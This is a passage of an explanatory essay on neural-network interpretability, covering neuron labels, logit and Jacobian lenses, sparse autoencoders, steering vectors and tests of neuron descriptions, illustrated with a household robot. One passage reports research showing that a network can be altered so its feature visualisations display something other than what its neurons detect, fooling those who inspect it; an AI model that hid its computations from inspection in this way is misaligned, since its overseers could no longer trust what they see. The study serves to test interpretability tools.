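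Two hundred neurons are still too many to list for someone standing in a kitchen, and naming only the one with the most credit wouldn't be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls the fact along several paths. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so each path is readable. But if the model can do without any one of these neurons, ablating them one at a time may give each little or no credit, as with the two neurons that could each have stopped the robot. It would then be false to say that the model's decision was because of any particular one of them.

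Small errors also accumulate across descriptions. If each description were wrong about 5% of the time, about ten of the 200 for a typical input would be misleading, and readers wouldn't know which. The error rate for hard cases is unknown, because Tigges and colleagues measured their 95% accuracy on the task of telling a neuron's texts apart from random ones.

Even a complete list of correct labels would not show how the neurons work together. For the robot, the list might include a neuron for vertical handles, one for shiny surfaces, one for gaps between panels and several for objects held in the gripper. The belief that the dishwasher is shut could be a pattern across all of these neurons, with no single neuron representing it, so the engineer could read the whole list without finding it.

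## Are layers, directions or learned features easier to understand than neurons?

If a pattern across several neurons encodes the robot's belief that the dishwasher is shut, the engineer needs to study a unit larger than a single neuron. It could be a whole layer, a direction (a fixed pattern across many of a layer's numbers), or a feature that a second network has learned to pick out. The choice matters because some of the numbers inside a network have no fixed meaning, and an engineer could rearrange them completely without changing what the robot does.

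### Coordinates that can change and coordinates that can't

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the robot's network stored "the door is shut" along (1, 1) and "the task is loading" along (1, −1). If s and t are the strengths of the two concepts, the stream is

h = s × (1, 1) + t × (1, −1) = (s + t, s − t)

Neither number means much by itself. The first rises with either concept, and the second is zero when neither concept is present or when both are. But no information is lost, because half the numbers' sum is s and half their difference is t.

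Suppose the engineer makes the stream hold the half sum and the half difference, so that it contains (s, t), and adjusts the next layer's weights to match. A neuron that applied weights of (1, 0) to the old stream received s + t. With weights of (1, 1), it receives s + t from the new stream. When both concepts are fully present, the old stream is (2, 0), the new one is (1, 1), and the neuron receives 2 from either. The robot behaves exactly as before, although each number in the stream now has a clear meaning, which neither had before. This is why Arora and colleagues' switch from an MLP block's outputs to its neurons' activations mattered so much.

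The trick fails inside an MLP block because the nonlinear function f acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, and f turns negative sums into zero, so the activations are (1, 0). If the engineer takes the half sum and half difference first, the sums become (0, 1), which f leaves unchanged. Reversing the change then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, the next layer can't undo a change of coordinates made before f. A neuron's axis is therefore part of how the network computes. That is a good reason to look at neurons first, and the 2026 evidence that many of them are readable strengthens it, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a meaning.

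Comparing two networks requires a measure that doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of their activations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two sets of activations as similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers to follow each one. Their similarity score is close to 1 when the activations give no sign that two networks use different procedures. It averaged 0.43 among the four procedures that sort the numbers, and 0.01 between those and the two that count them. So activations contain information about a network's procedure that doesn't depend on the coordinates, although the score can't identify the procedure.

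### Why "layer 20 decided" explains so little

Roughly speaking, the early layers of an image classifier detect edges, the middle layers detect textures and parts, and the late layers detect objects. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, most of the filters that matched objects were in the last convolutional layers. This pattern can help an engineer find where a type of information is likely to be, but it doesn't show what a layer did with a particular image.

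Suppose the robot's network gives the table a score of 3.0 and the dishwasher 2.9 after layer 19, and layer 20 adds 0.2 to the dishwasher. The dishwasher moves ahead at layer 20, but earlier layers supplied 2.9 of its 3.1 points. A fact that is readable in the stream after layer 20 may also have been there since an earlier layer. In a transformer, each layer works on every position of the input at once, so "layer 20" refers to thousands of numbers at each position and many unrelated computations.

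To say anything more specific, the engineer has to translate the layer's numbers. In language models, researchers can do this with the model's own vocabulary.

### Reading a layer as a list of words

A language model ends by rescaling the final residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix, W_U, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies these last steps to the stream after an earlier layer ℓ, as if the layers in between did nothing:

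logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens works if layer ℓ and the last layer use the same coordinates. Suppose the final step scores the word "shut" by the stream's first number and "load" by its second, but layer 20 stores them along (1, 1) and (1, −1). When only "shut" is present, the stream is (1, 1), and the logit lens gives both words the same score. If the later layers take half the sum and half the difference of the two numbers, we have to do the same before scoring. This gives (1, 0), which correctly scores "shut" above "load".

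The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the "John" neuron, estimates this missing step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by running the model on a prompt. They calculate how a small change to each number in the stream at layer ℓ and position t would change each number in the final stream, at that position and at all later ones. These rates form a matrix called a Jacobian. They then average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

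J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies the activation by this average before applying the usual last steps:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The Jacobian is averaged because the Jacobian from one prompt mostly reflects what the model is about to do with a concept in that text, while the average reflects a vector's more general tendency to make the model produce a word, now or later. The words at the top of the list are therefore ones the model is ready to use, whether or not it is about to write them.

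A third tool, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's final output. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The choice of tool can therefore change which layer a decision is attributed to. An engineer using the tuned lens might conclude that the model had settled on "red" by the 38% point, when it may only have been possible to guess the answer from early clues.

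Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The lens gave mostly noise before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, it gave words related to the task, and in the last few layers it gave the next token. The noise could have been a fault of the lens, so they ran a test without it. They fed the model a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation moved smoothly with the blend, but from around layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. This is evidence of a real change at that depth, but they don't know whether earlier layers contain concepts that the lens can't read.

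### Swapping one word for another

Each token has its own direction at each layer, and changing the activation along those directions tests whether the model uses them. To exchange "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions into a matrix V, calculated how much of each was in the activation (c), exchanged the two amounts and put the result back:

h_new = h + V × (c_swapped − c)

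The swap leaves anything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answered 8. After the swap it answered 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt. Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

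Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

Any direction correlated with spiders might also have worked. To check this, the researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part made from a few word directions, which explained roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped each part on 90 questions.

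| What they swapped | How often the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The word directions from the lens | 60% |
| The part of the averaged representation made from word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The small part of the activation produced most of the effect, and the rest acted mainly by changing the word directions in later layers. Ranking the parts by size would have put the less influential one first.

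A single edit can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question, one edit could have changed at most one answer. Swaps worked best for countries. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 with number words did. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the number of successful swaps to 101.

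The most useful result for explaining decisions comes from four tasks involving a Spanish passage: naming its language, naming an author who wrote in that language, continuing the passage and spotting a sentence in another language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers, with García Márquez becoming Victor Hugo, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish and identified the foreign sentence. The lens was right that the concept was present in every task, but only two tasks depended on it. Even a lens built from causal effects can't show that a concept mattered to a particular decision, because those effects are averages over other prompts.

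When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions over a wide range of layers. They interpret this as a difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but admit they can't predict which type a new task will be. A robot's practised movements might well be the automatic type.

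The lens also has only one direction per token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". The researchers' template lens, which averages the activations that come just before a given word, can detect whole words, but it sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the original lens differently. Because some positions contribute very noisy gradients, they grouped similar activations, computed a Jacobian for each group and learned how much weight to give each one. Their version finds intermediate steps more reliably.

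A harder problem is that the output is an unordered list. Gurnee and colleagues note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any sign of how they are related. For the robot, a list with "dishwasher" and "shut" would fit the belief that the dishwasher is shut and the goal of shutting it equally well. They also suggest that word directions may be so important in language models because these models can only produce tokens. If so, a network that outputs movements may rely less on directions that match words.

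### Features learned by a second network

Sparse autoencoders don't need a vocabulary. They are a response to superposition, which Linsefors still expects in the residual stream, if not in the neurons. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = f(W_in h + b)

ĥ = W_out z + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

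Each column of W_out is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation ĥ. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths.

Bricken and colleagues used this method on a one-layer language model and broke the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. These features were far easier to describe than the model's neurons. At least some also had the expected effect when forced on. One made the model write in base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, and another made it write in Arabic script.

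But the loss is lower when the total strength of the features is smaller, and the description with the smallest total need not use the network's own concepts. In the two-number example, the stream is (2, 0) when the door is shut and the task is loading. Suppose every dictionary item has a length of 1. With one item for each concept, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the autoencoder needs a strength of 1.41 on both, for a total of 2.83. If the dictionary has room for a third item, (1, 0), the autoencoder can use that item alone with a strength of 2. When the two concepts often occur together, training therefore favours a new feature for "shut door while loading", even if the network handles the door and the task separately.

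Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether real dictionaries have this problem. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some only replaced features that the smaller dictionary already had, but others improved its reconstruction, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Making the dictionary larger doesn't solve the problem, because many features can be broken down into more general ones. A second autoencoder, trained on the dictionary of the first, broke down a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The features an engineer finds therefore depend on the dictionary size the engineer chose.

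They still considered autoencoders useful and suggested choosing a size to suit the task, much as Williams and colleagues would. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) responded to the splitting with Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activation without help from the others, so the autoencoder keeps general features alongside specific ones. This reduced the problem and slightly lowered accuracy, but someone still has to choose the sizes.

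Reconstruction errors matter because an explanation based on features covers only what the features capture. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the replies, Neel Nanda agreed that the concern was reasonable but said that the right curve for converting prediction accuracy into computing power is hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

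### Good scores from untrained networks

Readable features are supposed to be evidence of what a network has learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They made these networks by replacing the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Randomisation tests for saliency maps use the same idea.

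For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and had to predict, using only the explanation, whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations about equally well for both. A control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test wasn't just too easy.

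The likely reason is that text itself is sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure. A feature in a random network that responds to a single word can be explained easily and correctly, even though training didn't produce it. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to, and found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained networks but still to only one or a few in random networks. This is some evidence that later layers are more abstract, because the trend appears only with training.

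Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' scores separated the two in one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smaller models. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. Given these differences, their result shows that a high average score is weak evidence of a learned computation, not that features from trained networks are illusory. They recommend always comparing the score with one from a random network.

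Independent evidence indicates that some autoencoder features are closer to what a model uses than word directions are. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP block amplified different directions. In the layers where readable words first appear, the block amplified the features most closely aligned with words even more than the word directions. They suggest that these features come closer to the real units because they don't have to match single tokens. Most features, however, did not align with words at all, and many of those tracked syntax and other bookkeeping.

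### One direction, four behaviours

Lenses and autoencoders both treat a concept as a direction in the activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In Chris Olah's version, adding two directions should combine their concepts, and a longer vector in the same direction should mean more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both in ordinary language models. The experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours, depending on which of four numbers multiplied it. One number made the responses negative in tone, and each of the other three produced only one of the remaining behaviours. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered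 the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

This is less mysterious than it sounds, because neurons have thresholds. Suppose α is the strength of a direction and f again turns negative sums into zero. Three neurons can compute

A = f(α) − 2f(α − 1) + f(α − 2)

At α = 1 this gives 1, and at α = 3 it gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Three more neurons with thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 can produce a signal B that is 0 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 3. The same direction then triggers A at α = 1 and B at α = 3. Real networks have hundreds of thousands of neurons with different thresholds, so a training procedure that searches for such a vector has many combinations to choose from.

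The directions a network uses by itself may behave better than these vectors, which nobody would find without searching for them. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that the usual alternatives are not clearly more natural. A common method subtracts the average activation without a behaviour from the average with it, but averages of activations are odd objects too, and vectors found by training steer better. The averaged vectors are also unreliable. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets, and on several of them it had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) studies the same problem in vectors made by subtracting averages.

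Still, the reply is somewhat persuasive, because a network that can respond to one direction in four ways may not do so at the strengths that occur in normal use. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. The country swaps suggest how such a definition might start, since they exchanged amounts that were already in the activation, and doubling the strength produced more of the expected answers. But they covered only one type of concept at two strengths, and we can't use a hypothesis that holds only within some range to interpret a direction outside it.

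Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Hewitt cites work by Engels and colleagues in which a model represented the days of the week as a ring. A ring needs at least two dimensions, and Monday is a point on it, so the ring has no single direction to increase.

Suppose the engineer finds a direction for "the door is shut", adds a large multiple of it to the robot's activations, and the robot turns towards the dishwasher. This shows what the network does when the direction is that strong. To claim that the robot turned last time because it represented the door as shut, the engineer would have to record how strong the direction was when the robot faced the real door, remove that amount, and see whether the robot still turns.

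## How can one tell whether a description of a neuron is right?

Suppose the engineer describes h₁, the neuron that contributed most to the robot's stop, as "active when a person is in the robot's path". The engineer has looked at only a few dozen scenes, but the description is supposed to hold for every scene the robot could encounter. It is too broad if the neuron doesn't respond to people who are sitting down, and too narrow if the neuron also responds to dogs. Even a description that fits every scene might not explain the stop, because the rest of the network might not use the activation as a sign of a person.

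Precision falls when a description is too broad, and recall falls when it is too narrow:

precision = inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron / all inputs that fit the description

recall = inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron / all inputs that activate the neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, because it misses the cat. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5.

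### Where descriptions come from

Researchers traditionally collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and name what those inputs have in common. Feature visualisation instead creates an artificial image that activates the neuron strongly. Since 2023, language models have written many of the descriptions. Bills and colleagues, for example, showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts that activated a neuron most and had it write a short description.

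Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, did the same for the features of sparse autoencoders. They recorded the features on 10 million tokens of text and gave a language model 40 excerpts for each one, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. Given only the strongest activations, the model wrote short, specific descriptions that missed many of the weaker ones. Excerpts from the whole range led to descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

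### Ways to test a description

The evaluator in these tests is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive.

| Test | What the evaluator does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Uses the description to decide whether a passage activates the neuron | Which word in the passage activates it |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token, for comparison with the real one | A description that is too broad, if few test passages contain the extra cases |
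| Writing new inputs | Writes inputs that fit the description and checks whether the neuron responds | Other things that activate the neuron |
| Intervention | Changes the activation and checks whether the output changes as the description implies | What normally activates the neuron |

Paulo and colleagues compared some of these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was highest, at 0.69, for a variant of detection in which the evaluator judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones.

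Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Across features, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between scores for describing what activates a feature and scores for describing its effects. A low score on the first three tests in the table therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is meaningless. Like the "John" neuron, it may be easier to describe by what it adds.

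The formula for the score also matters. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas. They started with the correct labels for a concept and either deleted half of them, which makes the description too narrow, or added as many wrong ones, which makes it too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including the ordinary correlation coefficient and F1, which combines precision and recall. In a common test, human raters judge whether a description fits the inputs that activate the neuron most. This test failed because it measures only recall. Correlation also failed when half the test inputs came from the top of the neuron's activation range, as they did in the work of Bills and colleagues.

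Researchers still rely on the inputs that activate a feature most. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads these inputs, then writes a description and gives a score. *ScopeSAE* checks GPT-4o's judgements against people's, but no judge can tell from these inputs alone what the feature does at lower activations.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean very little

Suppose a neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are right 95% of the time, both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the neuron fires on 100, and 95 of these are correctly predicted. But the neuron is also wrongly predicted to fire on 5% of the other 99,900 passages, which is 4,995. It therefore fires on fewer than 2% of the 5,090 passages where it is predicted to.

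On a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, the same description would have a precision of 95%. The correlation between its predictions and the neuron's firing would be 0.90 on that test but 0.13 on the full 100,000 passages. Accuracy on the full set would not help in judging the description, because a description that never predicted firing would be right 99.9% of the time.

The description's false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of its positives to be correct. Small tests cannot measure a rate that low. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each description on 14 passages, ten random and four chosen for their activations. A description with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms on ten random passages about 60% of the time. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 non-firing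 passages with no false alarms. Tigges and colleagues' 95% accuracy in telling passages apart does not show how precise their descriptions are at natural frequencies.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that paid raters wrongly judged whether a picture contained a concept about 13% of the time. At that rate, for a concept in 1 picture out of 1,000, false sightings would outnumber correct ones by about 150 to 1. The study therefore showed raters more of the pictures likely to affect the result, corrected for that selection in the calculation, and combined ratings in a way that allowed for errors. This reduced its estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

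They used the method to compare five ways of describing neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The average correlation between a description and the neuron's activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Remaining errors by raters probably lowered these figures, but they are still far below what one would expect if a few words captured most of what a neuron does. The best of the five was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

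### Errors in GPT-4's descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They picked 300 at random from those with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of neurons. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences with things that fit each description. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for whatever activated each neuron.

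The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information. But among these 300, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not do better.

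Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If 1 excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.05%. An evaluator who writes sentences to fit the description will find the error almost at once.

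They also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most such tasks, neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as the same number of randomly selected ones, though they did somewhat better on numbers.

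GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. When Huang and colleagues instead selected the same number of neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept, changing them had a much larger effect. If concepts are spread over many neurons, changing a few may do nothing even if their descriptions are right, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. But this doesn't explain the difference between the two selections, because both had the same number of neurons.

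Some descriptions are too vague to test. Over 30% of those in the collection contain the phrase "related to". One description, "mentions of pizza and related food items", may or may not cover pasta. An engineer who calls h₁ a neuron for "things related to people" would have trouble finding a scene that disproves the description.

### What happens below the strongest activations

Most methods of describing neurons look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's influence these inputs account for. They switched off each filter in the image classifier ResNet-50 and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a filter most accounted for only 1.5% of its total influence. The top tenth accounted for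 31%, and the top half for 77%.

A filter's weaker activations can also mean something different from its strongest ones. One filter responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each filter as a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation on every image. One such sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

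Tigges and colleagues found that influence was more concentrated at the extremes in their language model, so the ResNet figures may not apply to that model. But over a large body of text, those extremes include far more cases than the few dozen a describer sees. Whether a description applies to a single decision depends on how active the neuron was at the time. If h₁ was only moderately active when the robot stopped, a description based on its strongest activations may not apply to that stop.

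Feature visualisation looks for an input even more extreme than any real one. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. The "optimal" image for this neuron can be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from the visualisation process. The two are easy to tell apart because the visualisation process starts from random noise. In one example, the circuit passes on the signal of a feather neuron for photographs and that of a doughnut neuron for visualisation images, so the resulting neuron responds to feathers in photographs but its visualisation shows a doughnut. They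 also made visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Changing the visualisations of the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Manufacturers have little reason to modify a network to fool their own engineers, so the researchers also examined an unmodified one. For neurons in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, they compared how the network processed the class's visualisation and photographs of that class. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation for cats produced activations no more like those of cat photographs than like those of photographs of other things, so it activated the cat neuron through largely different processing.

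Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improved version of feature visualisation can fix this in general, as long as it only finds the inputs that give the highest and lowest activations. Suppose a neuron's activation runs from 0 to 1 and someone knows only the inputs that produce those two values. Many networks share these extremes but behave differently on other inputs, so for some of them any prediction will be off by at least 0.5 on some input. In the worst case, knowing the two inputs is no better than always guessing 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and only together with real images. Cammarata's second look at the cat-and-car neuron used both.

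### Different texts, different meanings

Real inputs can also mislead if they all come from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of Google's language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates. In novels, they were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

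The researchers then looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether a group contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top sentences for neurons and 14% of the groups of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the groups of top sentences for random directions in the layer's activations, which have no special role in the network. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

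These "neurons" were the 768 numbers in the layer's output, not the activations inside an MLP block. As with the residual stream, there is less reason to expect such numbers to have individual meanings, so the result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may avoid the illusion because it studied neurons that promote a particular next token and used more varied text. But the random-direction control applies to any kind of neuron, because a pattern among a neuron's top inputs is weak evidence about that neuron if random directions produce equally clear patterns.

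In a November 2026 essay, testingthewaters objected that the dataset determines how interpretable a model looks. BERT's neuron 221 supports this objection, since it shows that a description can fail even between ordinary kinds of text, such as novels and encyclopaedia articles. The essay reports no experiments, so it does not show that the recent descriptions of neurons would fail. Besides the unfamiliar texts already mentioned, testingthewaters proposes testing the descriptions on the system prompts that developers write and on strings of characters that make models behave strangely.

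The essay also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Many explanations may fail this test.

### Do explanations help people predict a network?

*Simulatability* is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. For example, a user might predict whether a robot would still go to the dishwasher first if the dishwasher's door were open.

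The results with people are discouraging. Leavitt and Morcos report that saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures in one study (Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2017), and that another found only a weak improvement (Alqaraawi and colleagues, 2020). For neurons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people the images that activated a neuron most and least, without written descriptions, and asked them to predict which new images would activate it strongly. According to Oikarinen and Weng, people could often make sense of the very highest activations, but the task quickly became difficult when the test covered more of the activation range.

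Such studies have to distinguish predicting the model's answer from knowing the right one. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, counted a prediction as successful if the person chose the same species as the model, even when the model was wrong. Otherwise, a birdwatcher could do well without learning anything from the explanation. Participants also rated their confidence on a four-point scale, averaging 2.95 when they identified the bird correctly and 2.32 when they did not.

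Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use language models instead of people, or alongside them, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) checked whether these language models rely on the explanations. Each model had to predict a text classifier's labels. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, models that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any explanation.

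Explanations added little to this for three of the four stand-ins, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. In a task to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The two descriptions led to the same score. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

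Hiding the class names created a different problem. An "explanation" that only matched names to the hidden classes beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including it as a baseline, using several stand-ins, and adding more cases in which the model makes mistakes.

People probably take similar shortcuts. Someone predicting what a household robot will do can usually be right by assuming it will do the sensible thing. A study in which the robot nearly always behaves sensibly would therefore show little benefit from any explanation, good or bad.

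### Testing the description of h₁

The engineer should first decide what "a person in the robot's path" covers, including how close the person has to be and whether a seated person counts. The test scenes should come from kitchens that were not used in writing the description. Someone who did not write the description should judge them, since Oikarinen and Weng warn that when one model both writes a description and tests it, a misunderstanding can go unnoticed.

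Random scenes would contain few of the cases that could prove the description wrong, so the engineer needs to look for these deliberately, such as a dog, a coat on a chair, a child on the floor, or an empty kitchen when the battery is low. To estimate how well the description works in ordinary use, the engineer can then weight each type of scene by how often it occurs, as in the study with paid raters. The engineer also needs to compare the description's score with the scores of other descriptions on the same scenes, such as one borrowed from another neuron and a generic one like "active when the robot is about to stop".

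For the causal check, the engineer can patch h₁'s activation from a scene with a person into the same scene without one. This should make the robot stop, and patching a randomly chosen neuron should not. But patching h₁ would stop the robot even if h₁ also responded to a low battery. To rule that out, the engineer needs the scenes with a low battery and no person.

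## What do people want to know when they ask a robot why?

Suppose the engineer's tests confirm that h₁ detects people in the robot's path. The engineer can use this to repair the robot or predict when it will stop. But a user who watches the robot drive past the cups and asks "why?" probably wants to hear about something other than h₁. Psychologists have long studied what people expect to hear when they ask why another person did something, and some now study what people expect when they ask the same about a robot.

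### Reasons, causes and background

The psychologist Bertram Malle's theory starts from the difference between what people do on purpose and what happens to them. According to *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007), people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, much as they would explain any physical event. They usually explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, the beliefs and desires that led the agent to decide on the action. For example, if Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, that wish was her reason, since she chose to study for that purpose. If the same wish made her nervous, it was only a cause, since she didn't choose to be nervous.

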